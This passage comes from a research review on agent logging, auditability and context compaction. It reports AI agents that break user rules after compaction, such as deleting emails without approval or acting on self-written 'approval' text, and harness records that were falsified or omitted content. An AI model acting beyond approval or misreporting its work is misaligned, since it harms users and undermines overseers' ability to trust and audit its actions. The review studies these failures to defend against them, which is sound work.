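| Tool-call log | 16.7% | 0% | 16.7% |
| Transfer records, checks by ordinary code only | 91.7% | 0% | 91.7% |
| Full transfer records | 98.3% | 0% | 98.3% |

The full records exposed 118 of the 120 faults. Without the model-based checks, they exposed 110. The only faults missed were constraints that compaction had dropped without also dropping a recognizable identifier. The links between inputs and outputs mattered most for finding the cause. When Shah and Kathrotia removed these links, the share of faults traced to the correct step fell from 98.3% to 48.3%.

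These figures probably overstate how well the design works, because the same two people chose the faults and built the detector. A tool-call log has no field for a dropped constraint or an incomplete rollback, so it was bound to miss many of the faults. The zero false alarms come from 120 controlled runs, not production work. The result is good evidence that these fields can expose these faults, but it doesn't establish how often an auditor would find the cause of a real incident.

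The records are small and quick to produce. They averaged 524 bytes, or about half a megabyte for a thousand transfers. Seven of the eight kinds took a median of 12.5 to 22.1 microseconds, and compaction took 81.6. These times exclude the model-based checks, which each need a model call. Shah and Kathrotia have not measured how much overhead the constraint check adds or how well it works on real failures. Agents that operate a screen need far more storage, since archiving a thousand full screenshots takes hundreds of megabytes or more.

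### When the chain is valid but the record is false

A hash chain shows that a record hasn't changed since the harness wrote it, but not that the record was true to begin with. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by making a coding agent's harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model never produced. The harness's own hash chain verified all 28 records.

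Harnesses that no one has tampered with also leave things out of the record. SWE-agent, a widely used coding harness, rejected replies that contained several tool calls at once and recorded neither the replies nor the rejections. This fault and a similar one affected 19 of its 28 runs with GPT-5.5. Trusted hardware wouldn't have fixed this, because the harness was running exactly as released and remote attestation would only have confirmed that the code was genuine.

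Careful reading does not reliably catch altered records either. When Dai and colleagues changed one item in each of 115 records, the best of three AI models detected only about half of the changes. Checking against a second, independent record worked much better. A process outside the harness logged everything that passed between the harness and the model, along with the programs that ran and the files that changed. Comparing this log with the harness's record revealed 64 of 66 alterations, with no false alarms on 84 unaltered records.

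The comparison rules in that test were fixed before the runs began. The model provider's copies of all 708 calls also matched the outside log byte for byte, so they could expose even an operator who falsified both local records. But the runs lasted at most seven minutes, and none of the 16 agent frameworks that Dai and colleagues examined kept a record that outsiders could check without trusting the software.

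*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) proves a related limit. Suppose a company says that a person approved every email its agent sent, and supplies a signed log as evidence. The log could be identical if the agent had sent one more email without approval and never recorded it, so no analysis of the log alone can rule this out, however strong its signatures are. The company needs an independent record, such as the log of a mail gateway that every email must pass through.

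Zhao and colleagues construct an example in which the agent's log passes verification and contains three emails, but the gateway's log contains four. Disproving the company's claim is easier than supporting it, because one email from the agent is enough if a complete, independent log of approvals has no approval for it. A confirmation in the agent's chat window doesn't count as an independent approval, because the agent's software wrote it.

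This limit also applies to Shah and Kathrotia's design, which trusts the harness and assumes the operator won't rewrite the store. They acknowledge an attacker could steer the agent to a channel the harness doesn't log, or flood the harness with events. Bindschaedler and colleagues suggest running the gateway for tool calls on trusted hardware, which would make the gateway harder to bypass but wouldn't cover every route around it.

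According to Zhao and colleagues, Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products. But it doesn't specify which records would prove a particular claim, or who should write them.

### Permanent records and the right to erasure

An agent's log may contain names, messages or medical details. Europe's data protection law, the GDPR, lets people ask for their personal data to be erased under certain conditions. If the chain covers the text itself, deleting a record makes the chain impossible to verify from that point on.

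Designers have proposed several ways around this. *Decentralized Inverse Transparency With Blockchain* (2023) describes keeping personal data off the chain and storing only a hash on it, so the operator can delete the data without breaking the chain. Alternatively, the operator can encrypt the data and destroy the key. *aiAuthZ* (2026) uses a related method that clears the encrypted contents of old entries, keeps their hashes, and records the erasure in the chain.

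Destroying a key erases the data it encrypted only if nobody can create the key again. Agent Flight Recorder derives each event's key from its batch key, so deleting an event's key doesn't erase the event while the batch key exists. The batch key comes from a master secret, and anyone who has that secret could derive the batch key again. Erasing one event may therefore require re-encrypting the rest of its batch under new keys.

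A hash left in the chain can also be a privacy problem. Someone who suspects that it stands for a particular email address can hash that address and compare the two. The Dutch data protection authority treated hashes as personal data partly for this reason, according to *Blockchain Security by Design Framework for Trust and Adoption in IoT Environment* (2021). The French authority was more lenient and accepted deleting the original data even if its hash remained, according to *A Blockchain based and GDPR-compliant design of a system for digital education* (2020). Shah and Kathrotia suggest keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, since nobody can test guesses against these hashes without the key. Bindschaedler and colleagues do not claim that destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, since this depends on the jurisdiction and on what the remaining metadata reveals.

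A more drastic option is a "chameleon" hash, which lets the holder of a secret replace a record without changing its hash. This makes true deletion possible, but it also lets the holder rewrite history undetected, which the chain was supposed to prevent.

Agents make erasure harder because they reuse what they read. A customer's message may survive in a compaction summary and in several memories after the operator deletes the original. Shah and Kathrotia's records could help the operator find those copies, but their design requires the original text to stay available as long as any memory derived from it exists. If the operator erases the text anyway, an auditor can still verify that the agent acted on something at that step, but can no longer read it.

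## Whether stronger models and longer windows are enough

Supporters of the first view expect lost state to become a smaller problem with each new model, as models read long inputs more accurately and make fewer mistakes. Supporters of the other three views think an agent needs durable state outside the context window however good its model is. Experiments on long inputs, long tasks and different harnesses can settle part of this dispute.

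### Accuracy over long inputs

A model can have a text in its context window and still fail to use it. "Lost in the Middle", a 2024 paper by Nelson Liu and colleagues, found that models used information least when it was in the middle of a long input. In 2025, the database company Chroma reported in "Context Rot" that accuracy fell as inputs grew, even when the task stayed the same. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites both, along with a study in which even blank padding lowered accuracy.

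Some recent models still do worst when the sentence they need is near the middle of the input. *General Decision Models* (2026) found this in tests of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.3 and Jev, a model that chooses among fixed options. The inputs were 4,000 to 16,000 tokens long, and even the longest would fill less than 2% of a million-token window.

The best models are now much better at finding a particular item. In the MRCR v2 test, according to CodingFleet, the input contains eight nearly identical items, such as poems on the same topic, and the model has to return a specific one, such as the fourth. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports almost perfect scores for the model of that name, released in September 2026. GraphWalks is harder because the model has to work through a network given as a list of links. In its breadth-first search task, the model starts at one point and follows links outward. The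 website Agentpedia quotes Anthropic's results for two Claude models. *GraphNIAH* (2026) tests reasoning about real-world networks in inputs padded with unrelated text.

| Test | Model | Score on shorter inputs | Score on longer inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRCR v2 | GPT-6 Astra | 100% (256,000–512,000 tokens) | 96.3% (512,000–1 million) |
| MRCR v2 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 91.5% (256,000–512,000) | 73.8% (512,000–1 million) |
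| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Mythos 5 | 91.1 (256,000) | 79.4 (1 million) |
| GraphWalks, breadth-first search | Claude Opus 4.8 | 85.9 (256,000) | 68.1 (1 million) |
| GraphNIAH | Gemini 3.8 Flash | 71% (200,000) | 60% (922,000) |

The MRCR results support the first view, since one model generation removed most of the loss at long lengths. But the type of task also matters. On million-token inputs, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 when it only had to find the points that link directly to a given one, and 79.4 on the search. In GraphNIAH, GPT-5.6 Luna scored only 38–44% at every length, so a longer window wouldn't have helped it much. The decline for Gemini 3.8 Flash was not statistically significant.

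Models can also fail when the input fits well within their context window. *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog* (2026) varied the number of deductive steps a question needed. GPT-5.5 stayed accurate up to 16 steps and then declined. Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy dropped sharply between 14 and 16 steps and was close to chance by 22.

Looking up a user's rule in an agent's history is similar to MRCR. Working out which files are current after 300 edits is more like the search task, and it is harder because, as Luo and colleagues point out, a long history mixes old evidence with the agent's own earlier judgments. The retrieval tests also specify what to look for, whereas Summer Yue's agent had to apply her rule about waiting for approval at the right moment without anyone asking about it.

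### How small errors add up

The calculation for Anadkat's twenty-step example extends to tasks of any length: with reliability *p* per step and no repairs, an agent completes *t* steps with probability *p*^*t*. At 99.9% reliability per step, a 1,000-step task succeeds about 37% of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this around to calculate the longest task a model can complete with a chosen success rate *s*:

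*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*)

With *s* at 50%, this gives:

| Reliability per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 70 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | about 690 | 37% |
| 99.99% | about 6,900 | 90% |

Raising per-step accuracy from 99.9% to 99.99% would barely change a model's score on a single-step test, but it would let the model manage tasks ten times as long. This is a good argument for the view that stronger models and longer windows are enough.

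An agent can do better than the formula if it notices and repairs its errors. At 99.9% reliability, repairing nine errors in ten before they do harm would also raise the chance of completing 1,000 steps to about 90%. *Finding the Right Fit* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) examined 192 error signals, such as failed commands, in a sample of runs on difficult command-line tasks. The models responded to 180 of them without a prompt from the harness. In 133 cases they diagnosed the problem or made a targeted fix, which worked 116 times.

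That repair rate is high, but it covers only errors that produced a signal. Many of the remaining failures came at the end, when an agent took its own check as proof that it had finished. A summary that omits a user's rule also produces no error message.

An agent can also do worse than the formula if one error leads to others. Sinha and colleagues isolated this effect with a task that needs no planning. They gave models a dictionary that mapped common five-letter words to numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when it had to answer without reasoning first, Qwen3-32B, the best model in this test, had less than a 50% chance of making no errors by turn 15.

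Accuracy on single turns also fell as the task went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. They counted a turn as correct if the model correctly updated its previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a perfect history, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, which suggests that length itself did some harm. Accuracy fell further as the share of errors in the history increased.

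In larger models, length alone had almost no effect on accuracy over 100 turns, but the models' own past errors still made them less accurate. When Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer, past errors no longer had this effect, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning didn't refer to the earlier totals, which suggests that they worked from the original words. An agent can do the same only if its original inputs are still available.

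Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

In realistic work, errors can also spread because later steps use the results of earlier ones. *LongDS-Bench* (2026) tested agents on long data analyses. Long-horizon errors, such as restoring the wrong version of the data, caused between 52% (GPT-5.4) and 69% (Kimi K2.6) of failures. The largest group was wrong intermediate results that the agent carried into later turns, and forgetting earlier information was less common. If an agent removes the wrong rows from a table, careful reasoning about the next step won't fix the mistake unless the agent rechecks the table.

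*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) proposes a formula in which the error rate grows with the number of steps *d*:

*ε*(*d*) = *ε*₀ + *γd*/*L*

Here *ε*₀ is the starting error rate, *γ* is how quickly the model's attention to earlier steps decays, and *L* is the number of steps over which it can reliably use its own earlier results. The paper puts *L* in the hundreds of steps, even for models whose windows hold hundreds of thousands of tokens. If the error rate rose steadily from 0.1% to 0.2% over 1,000 steps, the chance of success would be about 22%, compared with 37% if the rate stayed at 0.1%.

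Writing state down can help models keep track of it. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* notes that models in another study lost track of the round when they had to keep count implicitly. In the paper's own experiments, models wrote the counter out and didn't lose count.

### The same model in different harnesses

Shah and Kathrotia cite evidence that changing the harness around a model makes a large difference, which would mean that model quality is not all that matters. However, the original studies support a narrower claim.

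The largest difference in solve rates comes from *Coding Agents Have Converged* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which analyzed public submissions to SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 168 issues in one harness and 317 in another, a gap of 29.8 percentage points. The top thirty submissions, which use various models and harnesses, are only 8.8 points apart. However, different teams made these submissions at different times and with different amounts of work. Three submissions that paired one company's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 198, 277 and 314 issues, so harnesses with the same name can also differ a great deal.

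In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) ran two models in three harnesses on 50 tasks. OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose, while solve rates for the same model differed by at most 8 points. Part of the token gap may come from how the harnesses count tokens, which Vats and Golev also list as a possible cause. With one of the models, Goose's total averages only about 750 tokens per turn, which is very little for an agent that normally has to resend its instructions and history.

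Li and colleagues tested five models in each of four harnesses, and also tested the harnesses that OpenAI and Anthropic make for their own models. On 63 tasks from Terminal-Bench 4, Claude Opus 5 scored 57% in OpenHands and 30% in PI, while GPT-6 Astra scored 49% in OpenHands and 60% in PI. Which model did better depended on the harness. Some of the differences had simple causes. PI's shell had no default time limit, so 34 runs across two benchmarks hung on a final command that never returned. OpenHands ended 55 runs after repeated identical failures, and in 48 of those runs, Kimi K3 kept leaving out the same required part of an edit.

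None of these three studies systematically compared switching harnesses with rerunning the same one. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) did, using seven models and three harnesses. On the 45 hardest tasks from SWE-bench Verified, switching harnesses changed the outcome of a median 13% of tasks, and so did an identical rerun. No harness was consistently best. The larger gaps depended on the model. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B but led one rival by 14 points with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. Cost differences ranged from under 10% to a factor of three or four, far below a factor of 40.

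Two of the harnesses in this study handle long histories differently. Claude Code compacts them, while mini-SWE-agent has no context management and stops if the history outgrows the window. On 447 mostly easier tasks, their average solve rates across four models differed by only 0.2 points. This suggests that compaction adds little when the work usually fits in the window, but it doesn't show what happens on a task that lasts for days.

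*When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also found, across 52,168 runs, that harness rankings changed with the model and the benchmark. For a given model, the harness that solved the most tasks was not always the one that most often finished normally with a scorable result.

Harnesses make a larger difference when they change what state reaches the model. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can learn to solve unfamiliar interactive environments. Willison (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in the benchmark's default harness and 99.9% in OpenAI's, which keeps the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. The run in OpenAI's harness also cost less, at $19,000 instead of $26,000. The model came close to a perfect score only when software carried its earlier work forward. Since the model produced the saved reasoning itself, the result also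 fits the first view's claim that models know what they need to keep.

*StateAct* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) changes how an agent observes a computer. Its harness lets Claude Opus 4.8 read and edit files and application data with code, and hands work to a screen-operating agent only when necessary. A screenshot may show a spreadsheet total without revealing whether the cell contains a formula or a typed number, but code can check directly. On 108 long computer tasks, the success rate rose from 20.6% to 26.9%, and the cost per task fell from about $72 to $7.80. The gain is about seven tasks, so a rerun would be useful here too. A version that used only code earned less partial credit than the original screenshot-based agent.

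### What a better model can't replace

Better models should keep reducing losses from poor judgment, such as vague summaries, missed details and badly formed tool calls. In an early sign of this, Salle and colleagues found that the compaction threshold hardly affected models with million-token windows.

GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on the longest MRCR inputs, yet OpenAI still gave it records outside the context window. In Codex, the model can keep notes across context windows and search earlier windows for requirements or test results missing from its notes. OpenAI says this is because each compaction can leave out details, such as why a fix failed. The feature was experimental at launch, and OpenAI planned to make it the default for Astra. It needs a capable model to take good notes and search well, but the harness has to preserve the original text.

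No model can recover information that no longer exists, such as a transcript whose only copy was lost in a server crash. A model may be able to reconstruct some of the work from files, but not a conversation that left no trace in them.

Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed existing agent logs through a program that checks whether agents followed rules. The logs rarely included approvals and never included timestamps, so the program could do little more than flag risky types of action. Suppose a manager approves a refund on Monday, the harness doesn't record it, and a new session starts on Tuesday. A better model is more likely to ask the manager again than to guess, but it can't tell from its context whether the manager approved the refund. The delayed payments in Li's tests pose the same problem even for the strongest model.

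Supporters of the first view could reply that a good enough model would set up its own log. That may well work, but the log would have to be kept in storage that survives a crash, which is the durable state that supporters of the other views call for. An outside auditor also wouldn't be satisfied with a log that the agent can rewrite.

The open question is how much outside state helps when nothing crashes and no record is missing. An experiment could give an older and a newer model the same tasks, each several times longer than the context window, under three arrangements:

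- the model manages its own context, with no access to what it removes
- the model can also keep notes and search the full session log
- the harness also tracks the user's rules and the current state of the work, and puts them back into the prompt

All three arrangements would need the same token budget, because extra computation can improve results by itself. The researchers would measure completed tasks and broken rules. If the second and third arrangements helped the older model but changed the newer model's results no more than a rerun would, the first view would be right about this part of the problem. If their advantage stayed the same or grew with the newer model, better models would not replace outside state.

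The experiment would have to be large. Liu and Han calculate that researchers using 45 tasks would detect a 12-point difference between harnesses only about half the time. With 445 tasks, they would detect a difference of about 5 points 80% of the time. Running 445 tasks twice with each of two models in each of three arrangements takes 5,340 runs. GPT-6 Astra cost $4.66 per task in one harness on Terminal-Bench 4 and $19.94 in another, so at those rates the experiment would cost between $25,000 and $106,000. Tasks that overflow a million-token window would cost more. Researchers could save money by shrinking the window, as the NVIDIA team did, but they would learn less about how models handle very long inputs.

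## What compaction drops, and whether the user's rules survive

After compaction, an agent's context may still contain its task but not the user's rules for carrying it out. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Lost in Context Compaction* by recreating the situation Summer Yue described. They gave an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b an inbox of 460 emails (about 157,000 tokens), asked it to suggest deletions, and added "don't act until I tell you to". When the context passed 100,000 tokens, the harness compacted it using OpenClaw's summary prompt. A script then told the agent to continue but never approved any deletions.

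Wang and colleagues ran 20 sessions up to compaction, then continued each one five times, using a different phrase each time, such as "Keep going." The agent deleted nothing before compaction but deleted emails in 30 of the 100 continuations afterward. It did so in 28 of the 75 continuations where the summary had dropped the user's rule (37%) and in 2 of the 25 where the summary had kept it (8%). These percentages are rough because the 100 continuations share only 20 summaries.

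The result makes Yue's diagnosis more plausible, since an ordinary compaction was enough to produce the behavior she saw, but it can't prove what happened on her computer.

### How often a rule survives

Wang and colleagues also built a larger test, CONPACT. They wrote 15 side constraints, such as "draft them and let me send them myself" for emails, and planted each one in the first user message of 50 long histories. After compaction, a model judged whether the rule was still in the text. They did this with histories from tool-using agents, research agents and ordinary chats. These are the percentages of rules that survived:

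| Compaction method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep only the last five turns | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| LLMLingua-2 (deletes individual tokens) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-4-E4B, Anthropic's prompt | 12.5 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B, Anthropic's prompt | 2.1 | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, Anthropic's prompt | 18.5 | 8.4 | 1.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b, OpenClaw's prompt | 36.3 | 19.6 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini, Anthropic's prompt | 53.7 | 26.0 | 28.3 |
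| GPT-5.4-mini, OpenClaw's prompt | 88.4 | 98.0 | 6.7 |

The paper's headline figure of 17% is the average of these 24 results, which range from 0% to 98%. The chat histories were the hardest, perhaps because each one combined about 128 separate conversations.

Salle and colleagues studied larger models on jobs that last for hours: reproducing research papers, rebuilding command-line programs from scratch, and training small language models. They compared five methods:

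- an ordinary summary
- a summary combined with removal of old tool output
- a summary with the full history saved to a file
- a summary written after deleting the model's earlier reasoning
- a summary written by the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5

None beat the ordinary summary. On the research papers, GPT-5.4's score fell from 0.59 to 0.43 both when the harness deleted the model's reasoning and when Haiku wrote the summaries, while neither change affected Claude Opus 4.6 much. The compaction threshold hardly affected either model's scores.

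The summaries still lost rules. In the program-rebuilding benchmark, the prompt forbids copying the original program, using the internet, and submitting work derived from the original. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. The agent can recover its progress by rereading its files, but the rules exist only in its context. Scoring only the finished program doesn't measure this loss. *CompAct-Bench* (2026), a newer benchmark for compaction, also scores whether the agent can still complete its original task.

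Salle and colleagues then looked at 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions that still applied when compaction happened. The next summary dropped 19% of them. It dropped 36% of process instructions, such as "pause for review between phases", and 37% of scope exclusions, such as "don't touch X", but only 6% of feature requirements, which describe what to build. With a second model as judge, the overall loss was 24.5% and the broad pattern was the same.

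### Why 17% and 81% can both be right

Differences between the models probably explain much of the gap between the two figures. Most of CONPACT's summaries came from open models, which kept an average of 9% of rules across four combinations of model and prompt. GPT-5.4-mini kept about 50%, even though its histories were more than twice as long. The real coding sessions came from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In the program-rebuilding runs, Claude Opus 4.6 dropped an average of 0.51 of the three rules per summary, while GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73.

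Whether a rule survives also depends on its position. CONPACT normally puts the rule at the start, about 100,000 tokens before the request for a summary, whereas a real user can give instructions at any point. With gpt-oss-120b and OpenClaw's prompt, 36% of rules in the tool-use histories survived when placed at the start, 57% in the middle, and 80% in the last user message. Halving the length of the history raised survival to 59% for rules at the start and hardly changed it for rules in the last user message.

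The two studies also count different things. More than a third of the 269 instructions from real sessions were feature requirements, which CONPACT would mostly treat as part of the task. Without them, the survival rate in those sessions falls from 81% to about 74%. CONPACT's judge had to be strict about whether the rule was present, while the judge for the coding sessions also accepted a rule that the summary clearly implied.

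Wang and colleagues also tested 126 constraints that people had written in real GitHub issues, and the best method kept only 28.6% of them. So rules can be lost even when they are worded naturally, not just when they are planted in an unrelated conversation, where a sentence about bullet points is easy to overlook. A developer should expect a result closer to the 17% from a small open model with a rule given long ago, and closer to the 81% from Claude Code with a mixture of instructions.

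### What happens over many compactions

If a summary drops a rule, the next summary can't restore it unless someone states it again. Salle and colleagues' first summaries lost 0.92 of three rules, so each rule had about a 69% chance of surviving. If every later compaction carried the same independent risk, the chance of surviving *n* compactions would be 0.69^*n*. By the tenth, less than 3% of the rules would remain. In fact, about 36% did:

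| Compaction | Rules lost if the risk were constant and independent | Rules actually lost |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| 10th | 2.92 | 1.93 |
| 15th | 2.99 | 2.41 |
| 30th | 3.00 | 2.65 |

Differences between models could produce such a slow decline. If 40% of runs used a model that keeps each rule 99% of the time at each compaction, and the other 60% used one that keeps it 49% of the time, runs would lose an average of 0.93 rules at the first compaction and 1.91 by the tenth, almost exactly the observed numbers. The second model would lose nearly all its rules early on, and the rules that remain would come from runs using the first.

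However, the most careful model, Claude Opus 4.6, also compacted much less often. With the lowest threshold, it averaged about 5 compactions per run, compared with about 15 for GPT-5.4 and about 28 for GPT-5.3-Codex. Few Opus runs can have reached a tenth compaction, so many of the rules that remained by then were probably in GPT-5.4's summaries. This suggests that the risk of dropping a rule also falls as a run goes on. Once a rule has its own line in a summary, the model may copy that line into the next one. The rise after the tenth compaction may also partly reflect which runs lasted that long, since GPT-5.3-Codex dropped an average of 2.73 rules per summary over the whole run.

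In another experiment, later rounds of compaction dropped a larger share of the remaining rules than the first. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, put 20 project constraints, such as "Deploy only to EU regions", into an 88-turn conversation and compacted it repeatedly. After one, two and three rounds, 91%, 62% and 46% of the constraints remained. If every round had dropped 9%, as the first did, 75% would have remained after the third. But each round also compressed the conversation further, from 1/9 to 1/31 of its original length, so the later summaries had less room for rules. Zahn and Chana use these losses to argue for their own memory system, which stores facts outside the context.

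### Why summaries leave rules out

Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue the task. It needs a record of which file it was editing, but it can continue without a record that the internet is off limits, although it might then break that rule. This would explain why feature requirements survive much better than prohibitions.

Clearer instructions to the summarizer help, but rules still get lost. Salle and colleagues' summary prompt asked for "constraints, or preferences that should persist", and OpenClaw's prompt has a section for constraints, yet summaries made with both prompts still lost rules. When Wang and colleagues added an explicit request to preserve every lasting constraint to Anthropic's prompt, constraint survival in the chat histories rose from 1% to 25% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3% to 38% with Qwen3.

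Tighter length limits on summaries make the problem worse. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) cut the limit from 300 words to 15, and the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%.

Prohibitions can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, gave models formatting rules during a simulated debugging session with no compaction. Mistral Large 3 always included a required incident number, but its compliance with a ban on bullet points fell from 73% at turn 5 to 33% at turn 16. The same kind of gap appeared in three of the four models with detailed data, but not in Gemma 4 31B. Gamage tested only formatting rules, so rules about email or money may not fade at the same rate.

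In a similar test in CONPACT, Wang and colleagues asked gpt-oss-120b to choose between an answer that followed a rule and one that broke it. With the full history and no rule, the model chose correctly 46–51% of the time, about as often as by guessing. Putting the rule at the start of the same history raised this to only 59–71%. When the rule appeared after a summary, immediately before the question, the model chose correctly at least 93% of the time.

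### From a missing rule to a broken one

A dropped rule does harm only if the agent has a reason to break it, so Chen tested agents in that situation. In each of nine scenarios, an agent receives a policy, such as not emailing anyone outside the company, works through a long series of ordinary turns, and then gets a request it can fulfill only by breaking the policy. Software checks the agent's single tool call for the forbidden effect. Chen ran seven models through each scenario three times under each of seven conditions, for 1,323 episodes in total, including 189 with plain compaction.

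No model broke the policy while its full text was still in context. After one compaction, the models broke it in 30% of episodes, ranging from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Models that never received the policy took the forbidden action 47% of the time, because the request encouraged it.

Another model then judged which summaries had kept the rule. The episodes it judged covered five of the seven models and included some in which an attacker tried to have the rule removed. Agents broke the rule in none of the 90 cases where the summary kept it, and in 38% of the 315 where it didn't. The same contrast appeared when three models judged 81 compaction episodes by majority vote.

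Two further experiments give stronger evidence that the missing rule caused the violations. GLM-5.1 never broke a policy in an uncompacted history of 5,900 tokens. When a summary omitted the policy, GLM broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put the policy back into that summary, the rate returned to 0%. Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. Agents broke the rule in 7–13% of cases with GLM's summaries, but GLM itself broke it in 53% with DeepSeek's, so GLM's good record came mainly from writing better summaries.

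Compaction increased violations most for rules that a company makes for itself, such as spending limits. Violations of these rules rose by about 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for safety rules such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. Models often refuse to break such safety rules even without being told to.

In *The Missing Boundary*, Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that losing a rule leads to a violation only if the agent also has a tool for the forbidden action. In simulated tasks with five models, agents that had the tool took the forbidden action in 55% of runs when the context lacked the rule and 9% when it included the rule. In four scenarios that had proved especially risky, they did so in 87% of runs when the compacted context omitted the rule and 0% when it kept the rule. Ying and colleagues removed the rule on purpose, so the 87% doesn't indicate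 how often ordinary compaction leads to a violation.

The evidence from less contrived settings is weaker. Salle and colleagues checked whether agents in the program-rebuilding benchmark broke a rule more often after a summary had dropped it. The agents broke the rule in 0.6% of cases where it was missing from the summary and 0.3% of cases where it was present. In the coding sessions, agents violated 7 of the 24 dropped instructions that became relevant again (29%) and 26 of the 137 preserved ones (19%). Both differences could easily be due to chance.

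In 10 of the 12 Claude Opus 4.6 runs that broke a rule, the first violation came before any compaction, so compaction could not have caused it. That happened in only one of the 21 rule-breaking runs by the two GPT models. Most of the GPT runs first broke a rule after a summary had dropped it, but these models dropped most rules at almost every compaction, so the timing is only weak evidence that losing the rule led to the violation.

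*Ghost in the Context* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that when the harness treated a task rule as ordinary history, the rule could disappear or weaken as the context filled up. A separate test found no effect on behavior, with the model proposing no unsafe actions in 90 trials.

These results are compatible if losing a rule does more harm when the task gives the agent more reason to break it. Chen's final request can't be fulfilled without breaking the rule, whereas an agent rebuilding a program can go through many compactions without needing the internet. A better test would take real sessions in which compaction dropped a rule and continue each one twice, once with the rule restored to the summary and once without it. Salle and colleagues had 24 dropped instructions, but if the true violation rates were 29% and 19%, an ordinary comparison of two groups would need about 285 relevant cases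 in each to detect the difference 80% of the time.

### Is rewriting the problem, or shortening?

Methods that only delete text also lose rules, and CONPACT gives no evidence that they are safer than methods that rewrite the history. Keeping only the last five turns preserved almost none of the planted rules, because they were in the first message. Deleting individual tokens did no better. In Chen's tests, cutting off the oldest turns led to violations in 38% of cases, compared with 26% for a model-written summary. A method that kept the oldest turn as well as the recent ones led to no violations.

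Whether a rule survives therefore depends mostly on which text the method always keeps. The method in *RECAP* (2026) keeps the task instruction and the last few steps and summarizes the rest, as the NVIDIA team's standard setup does. This protects rules in the opening request, but a rule given in the middle of a session would survive only if the summary included it.

Rewriting can cause a different kind of damage by changing what a rule means. In *Prune the Summary, Not the History*, Min and Chen (2026) examined runs in which an agent used OpenClaw's summaries but always kept the user's original request as well. In one, the user wanted to send a friend movie titles "as per their request". The summary changed this to sending the list of movies, and the agent sent every title, including ones the friend hadn't asked for. Of 35 failed runs, 29 followed a specific entry in a summary, and 15 of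 these involved a constraint whose meaning had changed. The agents still had the correct wording in their context but acted on the newer, altered version.

Min and Chen's solution is a filter that deletes summary entries with no source in the tool results or the previous summary. It raised the share of tasks that agents solved in all three attempts by 2.1% to 8.9%. But the filter doesn't count the user's request as a source, so it can also delete an entry that repeats a rule from that request. That is acceptable only if the harness keeps the original request.

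*Masking* shortens the history without changing anything the user wrote. In *The Complexity Trap* (2025), Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues replaced tool results more than ten turns old with a short placeholder. Tool results made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn, so this saves a lot of space. On 500 software issues, Qwen3-Coder 480B solved 54.8% with masking at $0.61 per issue, 53.8% with summaries at $0.64, and 53.4% with the full history at $1.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning on did best with the full history, solving 40.4%, compared with 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

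Masking can't delete a user's rule, although Lindenbauer and colleagues didn't test whether agents keep following it. Masking leaves the agent's reasoning and actions in place, so the history keeps growing, and a long enough run will still need another method.

### Repeating, extracting and pinning rules

Researchers have tested several ways to put rules back or keep them out of the summary altogether. These results use different measures and tasks, so they don't form a ranking:

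| Remedy | Measure | Without it | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell the summarizer to keep constraints | Rules kept in chat histories | 1–3% | 25–38% |
| Repeat the rule after compaction | Continuations with unapproved deletions | 30% | 13% |
| Extract rules from user messages | Rules kept | 1–12% | 90–95% |
| Pin the rule | Policy violations | 30% | 0% |

The simplest fix is for the user to repeat the rule after compaction, but in the inbox experiment the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 continuations. In one, it wrote a sentence that looked like approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the delete tool at the same time, and it eventually deleted eight emails. The user also has to know that compaction has happened to know when to repeat the rule.

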